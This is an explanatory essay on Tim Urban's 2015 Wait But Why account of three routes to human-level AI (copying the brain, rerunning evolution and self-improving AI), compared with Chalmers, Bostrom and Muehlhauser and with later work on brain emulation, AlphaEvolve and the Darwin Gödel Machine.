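# Wait But Why's three routes to human-level AI: copying the brain, rerunning evolution, and self-improvement

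## What Urban wrote in 2015 and where the three routes came from

Wait But Why is a website of long, informal essays with rough drawings, on subjects ranging from procrastination to outer space. Tim Urban, who writes and illustrates it, founded it with Andrew Finn in 2013. In January 2015 Urban wrote a two-part post about artificial intelligence (AI). The first part, *The AI Revolution* (2015), dated 22 January, explains to readers with no technical background how computers might match and then surpass human intelligence. It names three methods that might make a computer as intelligent as a person: copying the human brain, imitating the evolution that produced the brain, and building an AI that does AI research on itself.

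Urban presented the three routes as the strategies he had come across most often in his reading. Philosophers and futurists had discussed all three for years, but the selection was his own, and it differs from the lists that specialists had drawn up.

### The ladder and the two keys

Urban sorted AI into three levels. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is software that matches or beats people at one specific thing, as spam filters and search engines already did in 2015. Urban titled his section on the AI of the time "A World Running on ANI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is human-level AI, which can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an intellect far beyond the best humans in practically every field, a definition Urban took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

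Urban expected AI to move quickly from human level to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improved version is better at making the next. This rapid rise is called an intelligence explosion. In one imagined case, a machine with the understanding of a four-year-old child becomes 170,000 times more intelligent than a human within hours. Urban described human-level AI as a station on the line rather than the terminus, an image that Ray Data Co picks out in its notes on the post, *The AI Revolution* (2026). In the second part, *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, he was more measured about dates. He took 2040 from surveys of experts as the middle estimate for human-level AI and added twenty years to reach superintelligence in 2060. Most of the second part is about what happens after that, which Urban thought would be either human extinction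 or something close to immortality.

The three routes belong to the lower half of the ladder, from narrow to human-level AI. Urban thought this required two things, which he called keys. One is computing power. He measured it in calculations per second and put the brain's capacity at about 10 quadrillion, using an estimate by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. (Computer scientists more often use FLOPS, or FLOPs per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer.) He expected that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, an affordable one would match the brain's capacity by 2025.

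Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, went through the post line by line that May in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015). He agreed that the hardware would probably be ready before the software but denied that AI strictly needs the brain's computing power. Planes don't work much like birds, and an efficient AI design might likewise need far less computing power than the brain uses. The more computing power engineers have, the cruder their design can be. On that view the keys are not really separate, because enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other.

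Urban's other key is making the computer smart. Speed alone does not make a computer understand more of the world, and he admitted that nobody knew how to add that understanding. He offered the three routes as possible ways to do it.

### Copying the brain

Urban called the first route "plagiarize the brain". He explained it with a joke about a pupil who cannot work out why his neighbour does so well, so he gives up and copies the neighbour's answers.

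Engineers can copy the brain to different degrees. The loosest form of copying borrows only a few ideas from biology. Urban's example was the artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. An untrained network guesses at random. Training strengthens the connections that produce right guesses and weakens those that produce wrong ones. After many rounds, the network can read handwriting, for example, without anyone having written rules for it.

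Whole brain emulation is the most extreme form of copying the brain. Urban described technicians who slice a brain into thin layers, scan each layer, assemble the scans into a detailed three-dimensional model and run it on a powerful computer. If they did this accurately enough, the model would have the memories and personality of the brain's owner. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), divides the process into scanning the brain, translating the scans into a model, and simulating the model on sufficient hardware. The translation must produce, among other things, a connectome (a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them). Urban believed that scientists had just emulated the brain of a millimetre-long flatworm, and he expected an ant's and then a mouse's to follow. Muehlhauser denied outright that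 the flatworm's brain had been emulated.

Emulation is attractive because it requires no theory of intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers developed the idea carefully in *The Singularity* (2010), five years before Urban. He argued that the human brain is a machine and that people will before long be able to emulate it, meaning simulate its inner processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. If they do, he argued, there will be AI, a term he reserved for intelligence at least equal to an average human's. He concluded that human-level AI will arrive unless a disaster or a decision not to proceed prevents it.

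Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a step, and Chalmers named people who had. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computer program could reproduce human thinking. Chalmers replied that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer, so if the brain uses exotic quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a perfect imitation of a brain might still have no mind. For this argument Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour, since machines that act superintelligently will transform the world whether or not they have minds.

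That is an argument about possibility, and by "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries. Urban, by contrast, wrote that according to "optimistic estimates," science would reverse-engineer the brain by 2030. In the sentence as Muehlhauser quotes it, Urban doesn't identify who made the estimates.

The figure probably came from Kurzweil, though the evidence doesn't document the link. Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) reported his view that reverse-engineering the brain might be just two decades away, and the line under the headline gave 2030. Chalmers also attributed to him a forecast of human-level AI by 2030, based on an estimate of when brain emulation would become possible. Chalmers added that most neuroscientists seemed to find that estimate overoptimistic. Urban knew Kurzweil's work, and in the second part of the post he gave Kurzweil's date for human-level AI as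 2029.

If the 2030 estimate is Kurzweil's, Urban also put it in a different context. Kurzweil told his audience in 2010 that the real objective was to understand the principle on which the brain operates, not necessarily to build a grand simulation. As Wired reported his argument, the genome contains the brain's design and comes to about 800 million bytes, or some 50 million when compressed. About half of this concerns the brain, so the design should fit in roughly a million lines of code. That is a reason to think people could understand the brain's design, but it is weak evidence that anyone will soon copy a particular brain slice by slice. Urban tied the estimate to reverse engineering too, but he put it under a heading that also covers emulation, so a newcomer could easily take it as a date for both.

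### Rerunning evolution

Urban next suggested that if the brain proves too complicated to copy, engineers might run something like evolution on computers, since evolution made the brain. This is like a pupil who cannot copy a neighbour's answers but can copy how the neighbour studies.

The evolution route uses a genetic algorithm, also known as an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best of many candidate solutions, mixes or mutates them, and repeats. In Urban's version, a population of programs attempts a set of tasks. The most successful programs breed, each passing part of its code to a new program, and the failures drop out. The engineers' main job is to automate the testing and breeding so that the cycle can run for a very large number of generations.

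Urban conceded that natural evolution took billions of years, but he thought engineers would have several advantages. They could steer mutations, which in nature are random and mostly useless. They could also reward intelligence directly, whereas natural evolution isn't directed toward intelligence and sometimes selects against it because a large brain uses a lot of energy. And they could skip much of the biology, such as the way cells obtain energy, because computers run on electricity. He was sure the process would be far faster than natural evolution but unsure whether it would be fast enough.

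This idea rests on an argument that Chalmers made alongside the one from emulation. He argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence without understanding or foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and before long. But according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom accepted only that evolution proves human-level intelligence is possible. He thought it unclear how much this reveals about the effort involved, and his rough calculation put a rerun out of reach for about a century. He also warned against inferring that evolution was ever likely to produce intelligence. Observers exist only on planets where it did, so humans would find that they had evolved intelligence even if this were extraordinarily rare.

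### An AI that improves itself

Urban introduced the self-improvement route with a classroom analogy in which desperate pupils try to program the test to take itself. The computer he had in mind would have two main skills, doing research on AI and rewriting its own code. Besides learning facts and practising tasks, it would work on its own architecture, with the job of making itself smarter.

Urban thought self-improvement might be the most promising of the three methods. Further on he made a stronger claim, which Muehlhauser quotes and disputes, that "most of our current models for getting to AGI" have the AI getting there by self-improvement. The strongest argument for this method is that people would only have to build one competent system that specialises in building better AI, and then let the improvements compound, rather than design a general intelligence themselves.

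The idea that self-improvement compounds goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 article, which Chalmers quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design even better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

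Good's machine, however, starts out above human level. Chalmers also applied Good's idea to a machine already smarter than humans. He divided the argument for superintelligence into three premises: that there will be human-level AI, that it will soon be extended to something smarter than any human, and that this smarter AI will soon be greatly amplified. Good's reasoning supports the third premise. Chalmers used emulation and evolution to explain how AI could reach human level in the first place.

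In Urban's account, self-improvement takes AI to human level and then to superintelligence. Bostrom called a machine that could do both a "seed AI", meaning a modest AI that bootstraps itself into an impressive one by improving its own architecture. The AI computer scientist Urban described is a seed AI, though he didn't call it that.

### Three lists side by side

Chalmers considered four methods of producing AI: brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning. He asked which of them people could extend beyond human level. Programmers who write an AI by hand can presumably improve the program, and those who train or evolve one can improve the training or the evolutionary search. Brain emulation is harder to extend, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is not more intelligent. A fast or modified copy might still help people find another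 way to reach greater intelligence.

Bostrom's list covers possible routes to superintelligence, whereas Urban's covers routes to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives Bostrom's five paths as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition (making human brains themselves work better), brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organizations. Bostrom discussed evolution, designs that borrow from the brain, and seed AI under artificial intelligence rather than as separate paths.

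| Way forward | Chalmers, 2010 | Bostrom, 2014 | Urban, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulating a whole brain | A method | A separate path | Far end of "plagiarize the brain" |
| Borrowing ideas from the brain | Not a separate method | Part of artificial intelligence | Mild end of "plagiarize the brain" |
| Artificial evolution | A method | Part of artificial intelligence | A route |
| Direct programming | A method | Part of artificial intelligence | Absent |
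| Machine learning | A method | A central feature of human-level AI | Only as neural networks, under the brain |
| Self-improving AI | A step after human level | Part of artificial intelligence (seed AI) | A route |
| Better human brains, interfaces, organizations | Absent | Three separate paths | Absent |

Some of the gaps in Urban's column follow from his question. He asked how to make a computer smart, and neither a drug that sharpens memory nor a better-run research institute does that. He also combined two approaches that Bostrom kept apart, brain emulation and brain-inspired design. Bostrom separated them because a close copy of a brain might have much the same mental characteristics as the person it came from, while an AI built on a few insights about brains might be very unlike a human. Urban put both on one scale of plagiarism, which makes the route easy to remember but hides how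 little the two projects share.

Urban's most important omissions are direct programming and machine learning as routes in their own right, since AI researchers were using these methods in 2015. He gave beginners a fair sketch of machine learning, describing a network that strengthens some connections and weakens others, but he presented it as an example of imitating the brain, which it resembles only slightly. Engineers usually train a neural network by gradient descent: they compute how each connection affects the error, then adjust all the connections slightly to reduce it. They can do that without knowing anything about neurons. Muehlhauser objected that artificial neural networks, which arguably date from the 1940s, mimic the brain only in the most basic sense. He thought temporal-difference learning, in which a program uses later predictions to correct earlier ones, would have been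 a more specific example, except that computer scientists were using it before anyone discovered that the brain does too.

Experts at the time also ranked the options differently from Urban. The survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that he cited for his dates also asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that whole brain emulation got 46 per cent among people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and zero among the hundred most-cited AI researchers. A writer who learned the subject from futurists would naturally put copying the brain near the top of the list, but would probably have left it off after asking the field's leading researchers.

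### What Urban credited

Urban was generally open about his sources. The footnotes to the second part cite *Superintelligence* more than once, including its tenth chapter, from which he took three ways a superintelligent system might operate, so he clearly had the book to hand that month and drew on it. He also cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, an early statement of the idea that AI progress could feed on itself, and discussed Kurzweil at length, with some criticism.

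No such credit has turned up for the three routes themselves, so the case rests on resemblance, which is close with Bostrom. Under artificial intelligence, Bostrom discusses evolution, then the brain, then self-improvement, which are Urban's three routes in a different order. Bostrom's chapter also contains two of the advantages that Urban gave engineers over nature: natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and intelligence uses energy. The simplest explanation is that Urban read the chapter, moved the brain to the front and included emulation in that route. This remains an inference, since all of these ideas were in circulation and Urban read widely.

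There is less evidence that Urban drew directly on Chalmers. Their lists share only emulation and evolution, and Urban could have found both in Bostrom, who cites Chalmers on evolution. Chalmers also lists machine learning as a separate method, which Urban does not.

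## Whether a brain can be copied or evolution rerun

Urban hoped that scientists would work up from emulating a worm's brain to an ant's, a mouse's and eventually a person's. The argument depends on the worm's brain, which he believed scientists had already emulated. Nobody had done so by January 2015, and the problem was still unsolved ten years later.

### What emulation requires

Scanning destroys the brain, because technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. To translate the images into a model, software traces each neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes, which yields a map of the connections between neurons, called the connectome. Modellers then have to give every neuron and synapse (a junction where one neuron passes signals to another) a rule for how it behaves, such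 as how strongly it responds. A computer runs the simulation by applying those rules moment by moment, ideally while the model controls a simulated body.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add another job, recording the activity of living brains. Modellers need the recordings to work out the rules and later to check whether the model behaves like the animal.

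They also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to reproduce what a system does, while an emulation has to do so for the same internal reasons. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report that it couldn't.

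Experts disagree about how much detail a faithful copy of a brain needs. The connections between neurons and a simple model of each one might be enough. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that a copy would have to include molecular detail, which he thinks makes the project infeasible. Bostrom was more hopeful and thought the necessary technologies could be attained by very roughly the middle of this century.

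### The worm

The animal in Urban's example, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, is a roundworm rather than a flatworm and has 302 neurons by the usual count. Biologists published a map of its nervous system in 1986, after 15 years of work in which they traced neurons by hand on printed images. Muehlhauser wrote "No we haven't" in denying that anyone had emulated it.

Urban probably got the idea from news of a Lego robot that Timothy Busbice connected in late 2014 to software from OpenWorm, a project to build a complete digital worm. Anyone who saw Smithsonian Magazine's *We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body* could easily have concluded that the emulation was complete. The wording of Urban's post fits this explanation. Gizmodo Australia's republished copy reads "we've not yet just recently been able to emulate" the worm, which makes sense if Urban first wrote that nobody had managed it, struck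 out "not yet" when he saw the news, and the strikethrough was lost in copying.

Markert's *Ghost in the Shell* describes how the robot rolled forward, hit an obstacle, backed up, turned slightly and tried again until it got past. A commenter on Hackaday's *Gift Your Next Robot With The Brain Of A Roundworm* (2014) explained that the program stored no memories and worked entirely from how the simulated neurons were wired. But a few lines of ordinary code can produce the same simple behaviour. There were not yet any recordings that could have shown whether the simulated neurons behaved like a worm's.

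A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not what happens when a signal arrives. A researcher who is trying to simulate the worm writes in Asterisk that the map leaves out the strength of each synapse, the electrical properties of each cell, and the threshold at which it fires. Some of these change as the animal learns. Electron microscopes can't measure these properties because they work on slices of dead tissue. For decades the alternative was to attach electrodes to living neurons, about three at a time.

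Some signals bypass the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

Modellers have had to fill these gaps with assumptions. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University used machine learning to find values that made a simulated worm respond to a poke as a real one would. This method guarantees the right response but doesn't show that the values are right. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who planned to measure living worms with light, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012.

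A model that Chinese researchers published in 2024 covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, an essay by a former worm researcher, criticizes the model because it can only zigzag forward and does not learn, but Zanichelli and colleagues count its realistic movement as an important early success. They also describe a model that uses much less biological detail, for which Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. By the definitions above, this is simulation, and it shows that good predictions don't require a copied brain. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* still proposes the worm as a test bed for "a first actual attempt" at building a brain model from its parts.

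### Flies, mice and people

Scientists have made much more progress on mapping. In October 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, roughly the ant's place on Urban's ladder. Philip Shiu, a researcher on the project, used it to build a model of the brain. When he activated the neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis. Asterisk reports that other researchers have used the model to predict activity involved in grooming and movement, but that Shiu calls it extremely simplified.

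Eon Systems, a company that lists Shiu on its team, has since put a fly model in a simulated body. Envisioning's *Neither Artificial Nor Intelligent (132)* puts the model at 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* says the fly walks, grooms and feeds with no hand-coded behaviours and no machine learning. If that is true, it is better evidence for copying than anything done with the worm. But these are the company's own claims, and it also describes filling its connectomes with "learned neuron models".

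AInauten's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that after scientists mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons, software engineers trained the connectome to play the video game Doom. If training can make a fly's wiring do something no fly does, a model may walk without copying the way a fly walks. To find out, its builders would have to compare its internal activity with a real fly's.

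A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of mouse brain that scientists have mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the tracing. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing another $7–21 billion.

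AI has since made the checking much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion and a human brain more than $8 trillion. The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain.

Urban told readers who found the gap hopeless to remember the power of exponential progress, which was reasonable advice about computers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOPS, which a single advanced chip can supply, although the chip has too little memory to hold the model. But Muehlhauser had warned that scanning and neuroscience would lag far behind computing power, and he was right about neuroscience. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a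 glance* (2025) identifies the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

This shortage gets worse in larger animals. Microscopes can record living neurons only to a depth of about three-quarters of a millimetre, because light doesn't penetrate further. That is enough for a worm, a fly or a young zebrafish, but not for a whole mouse brain. Even in the worm, researchers have recorded only about half the neurons at once. Modellers hope to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and apply the method to brains they can't record in full. Carboncopies expects "a reasonably straightforward progression" from simple animals to complex ones, and may turn out to be right if this method works. Without it, a complete map of a mouse brain will not be enough to simulate the brain.

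Urban's optimistic date of 2030 for reverse-engineering the human brain had supporters, though Muehlhauser suspected that almost none were neuroscientists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll from a 2006 AI conference, in which 25 of 89 respondents thought that within 25 years science would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. In 2013, the neuroscientist Henry Markram won about a billion euros from the European Union for a project to simulate the human brain, but the project didn't meet its goals.

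### Whether artificial neural networks are copies

Urban also counted artificial neural networks as a mild form of copying the brain. If they do count, the route has been a great success, since these networks underlie today's most powerful AI.

Their history supports him. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* traces them to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as devices that are either on or off and showed that networks of these devices could calculate. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out that the brain strengthens the pathways it uses. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt built on this with the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Later, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that a cat's visual system detects simple features first and combines them in later layers, an arrangement that image-recognition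 networks still use. The neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko and her team also found that artificial networks and human brains process sentences in similar ways.

But artificial networks only loosely resemble the brain. The historian Matthew Cobb calls McCulloch and Pitts's account of the nervous system "complete rubbish". Real neurons vary enormously and signal by how often they fire, as well as by whether they fire. Chemicals that spread through the brain also change how whole circuits behave, and standard artificial networks have no equivalent. Imitating a single biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers.

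The training differs too. For decades researchers couldn't train networks of more than two layers, because they had no good way to tell which connections had caused an error. They solved this with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate each connection's share of it. Gradient descent then uses those shares to adjust the connections. According to Quanta Magazine, the method was not directly based on neuroscience.

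Artificial neural networks copy the brain only in the loosest of Urban's senses, and they are not a step towards emulation. On the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use to rate brain models, a typical artificial network is at the opposite end from an emulation because it has one type of neuron and little or no representation of time. The success of these networks is no reason to expect an emulation of a scanned mouse brain any sooner.

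### How artificial evolution works

When Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 29 per cent of respondents chose evolutionary algorithms and the same share chose whole brain emulation. Cognitive science led with 48 per cent, and 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks. None of the most-cited AI researchers chose emulation, but only 29 of them replied. Support for evolutionary algorithms did not differ significantly between groups.

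Suppose engineers want to evolve a program that steers a simulated robot through a maze. They write each candidate as a list of a thousand numbers that determine how the robot reacts to what it senses, and they start with 200 random lists. They run every candidate and score it by how far the robot gets, a rule called the fitness function. They discard the low scorers and make new candidates by taking some numbers from one survivor and the rest from another, then changing a few at random. They repeat this process with the new candidates until the scores stop improving, and they don't need to understand why the best program works.

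A participant in the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* discussion added another advantage over nature to those Urban listed: engineers can sacrifice most of the population for the sake of the search, while a species cannot. These are real advantages, but they don't show how large the search would be.

### What the human brain proves

Carl Shulman and Bostrom explain Bostrom's warning about observers more fully in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, whether that happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, so they can't infer the odds from their existence alone.

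The odds of evolution producing human-level intelligence affect how much computing a rerun would need. If the chance on a planet like Earth is one in a million, engineers who faithfully simulate the whole history once will almost certainly fail to produce it, and should expect to need about a million attempts.

Shulman and Bostrom didn't think the objection was fatal. Some theories of how to reason from one's own existence remove it entirely, because they treat that existence as evidence for universes with many observers. Even without such a theory, crows and octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from apes, which suggests that at least the earlier steps are not extremely rare. The last step, to human intelligence, happened only once on Earth, so it is the hardest to judge.

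### The cost of a rerun

One participant in the reading group reported Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed to rerun evolution as 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPS, sustained for a year. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the low end comes to roughly 3 × 10³⁷ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest known training runs of 2025. The low-end rerun would need about 60 billion times as many operations, and still about 600 million times as many as a training run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's.

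The same participant suggested ways to close the gap. Testing a human being's fitness takes decades in nature, but a well-designed environment might give an equally good estimate in an hour, which would save about five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000). Better-chosen mutations might save a few more. The largest saving, perhaps ten orders of magnitude, would come from gradient descent. Testing a mutated candidate yields one score, whereas backpropagation calculates in one pass how every connection in a network should change, so its advantage grows with the number of connections.

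| Operations needed | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun at nature's pace | 3 × 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| With one-hour fitness tests | 3 × 10³² | 3 × 10⁴² |
| With gradient descent as well | 3 × 10²² | 3 × 10³² |

With both savings, the low estimate falls well below the computation companies already use for training. The participant gave more than a 1 per cent chance that the project would have been feasible in 2014, given a clean theory of evolution and enough motivation. But an engineer who adjusts the connections by gradient descent is training a neural network in the ordinary way rather than breeding candidates. If the search still uses mutation and selection, even the low estimate with one-hour tests is about 600,000 times the Grok 4 figure.

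Another participant pointed out that the estimate covers only the simulated neurons and leaves out the fitness function, which typically takes the most computation in an evolutionary search. Nobody knows what that function should be. Human intelligence may have emerged from an arms race among people who were already clever and had to cooperate and compete with one another. To recreate that, engineers would need tests on which a general intelligence reliably beats a collection of specialised tricks. This is a more serious problem than the amount of computation, because faster computers don't solve it.

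### What evolutionary search does now

Evolutionary search has proved useful for narrower problems, where a computer can score each answer with little computation. The best-known recent example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Engineers give it a working program and an automatic test. A large language model (a neural network trained on text) proposes changes, the test scores the results, and the system keeps promising programs as starting points for further changes. The language model supplies the "targeted tweaks" that Urban imagined in place of random mutations.

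Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method since 1969. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve does not rerun evolution, because it breeds programs for specific tasks and depends on a language model that engineers have already trained by gradient descent. One of its programs sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of language models AlphaEvolve runs on, and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

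## Whether AI reaches human level by improving itself or through human engineering

AlphaEvolve's contribution to training Gemini is a small example of AI helping to improve AI, the route Urban thought might be the most promising. Muehlhauser replied "They do? Says who?" to Urban's claim that most current ideas for reaching human level relied on this route.

Muehlhauser also expected AI to get from human level to superintelligence mostly or entirely by improving itself. But he thought people would do most of the earlier engineering, probably until relatively shortly before the leading project had something worth calling human-level AI.

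Urban had also written that many organisations working on AI were trying to build AI that could improve on its own. Muehlhauser replied that this was true only of machine learning, in which programs get better with training. He said almost nobody in 2015 was working directly on recursive self-improvement, because it was too far beyond what AI could do. He named one debatable exception, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself, but added that very few people thought it would matter much for human-level AI.

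Urban overstated what people believed in 2015. Chalmers placed self-improvement mainly after AI reaches human level, and Bostrom treated a seed AI as one possibility among several. But the number of people who worked on self-improvement in 2015 doesn't determine how AI will reach human level, so Urban could still be right about the route.

### The best case for each view

In Urban's favour, an AI doesn't have to match people at everything before it can improve itself. It only has to be good at AI research, much of which happens on computers, where a program can write code, run it and see the result. Chalmers made a similar point when he restated Good's argument without the word "intelligence". The argument needs only some ability that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability, and he suggested programming as a candidate. A machine that is bad at diplomacy but programs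 better than its makers might still create an even better programmer. Chalmers left open how much other abilities would improve along with programming.

Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, quotes Urban's example of an AI at the level of a "human village idiot" that starts improving its own intelligence, reaches Einstein's level and then makes bigger and bigger leaps. At the start of the example, the AI has already come nearly all the way from the spam filters of 2015 to human level. Urban's example leaves out how it got there, so it doesn't show that AI would reach human level by improving itself.

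*Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of an online book, supports Muehlhauser's view. It compares a new AI to a baby. A new AI that had to improve itself would almost immediately stop making progress, so people use their own knowledge to improve it until it can make improvements large enough to lead to others. The chapter's example is EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980 that could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for finding new rules. The modified rules worked noticeably better and produced a few more improvements, but then the process stalled.

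Muehlhauser also pointed out that a lot of knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and that a fast thinker still has to wait for slow processes to finish. Even a one-second experiment is slow for a computer. This applies to AI research too, because testing a new training method means training something with it.

### When improvements compound

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis.

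Suppose human intelligence is 100 on some scale and people build a machine at 110. If the thesis holds, that machine can design one 10 per cent better than itself, at 121, which can design one at 133. But the returns might diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent increase yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

| Generation | Gain stays at 10 per cent | Gain halves each time |
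|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118 |
| 5 | 161 | 121 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121 |

With steady gains, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as a person, a level Chalmers offered as one possible threshold for superintelligence. No machine reaches 122 if the gains keep halving.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he leaned towards thinking the thesis plausible. He argued that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. The example gives his argument less support than it seems to, because Turing worked when the field was new, and diminishing returns set in after researchers have made the easier discoveries.

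He also said that the process could in principle start below human level. A machine at 50 on the same scale that improved by 10 per cent each generation would pass human level in the eighth. If its gains halved each time, it would stop at about 61. Urban's route could therefore work in principle, but it needs a machine that can keep improving itself while it is less intelligent than people. Chalmers thought it wasn't obvious that such machines would exist. His clearest example of a system able to create something more intelligent than itself was humanity.

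A machine that stops improving itself at 61 may still reach 100, because its engineers can find the next improvement themselves, use the better machine as a tool, and repeat. AI then reaches human level with some help from AI, but the process depends on people throughout.

### How engineers built the leading models

People designed and ran the process that produced the AI closest to human level in the decade after Urban's post. Engineers chose the structure of a large neural network and trained it by gradient descent on an enormous amount of material, most of it made by people. In the main training exercise, the network predicts what comes next in a text, and gradient descent adjusts its connections to make the correct continuation more likely. After many predictions, it has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

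Google DeepMind says it trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, on web documents, code, images, audio and video in this first stage. In the second stage, the company used instructions paired with suitable responses, records of which answers people preferred, and examples of tool use.

Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score may come from a second model trained to predict what people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a sum is correct.

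This process doesn't fit any of Urban's three routes well. The networks resemble brains only loosely, and gradient descent doesn't breed a population of candidates. It is a form of machine learning, which Chalmers listed as a separate method and Urban did not. Reinforcement learning comes closest to self-improvement, because the model learns from its own attempts as well as from human examples. But people choose the tasks, write the scoring rules and design the training procedure, and the training doesn't in itself make the model better at designing the next one.

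Muehlhauser had already addressed this possibility by distinguishing machine learning from recursive self-improvement. If every program that gets better with practice counts as self-improving, Urban's sentence is true of nearly all modern AI and predicts very little. In the stricter sense, AI improves itself by doing more of the work of building its successor, and people did most of that work up to about 2025, as Muehlhauser expected.

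### A program that rewrites its own code

In May 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues published *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which describes a system much closer to what Urban had in mind. The name refers to Schmidhuber's design, which would change its own code only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for real software, so Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead.

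The system starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets an existing language model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, usually one that has scored well or has few descendants. It uses a language model to analyze that agent's failures and suggest a change, which the agent then makes to its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker versions stay in the archive too, because some lead to better ones later.

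After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

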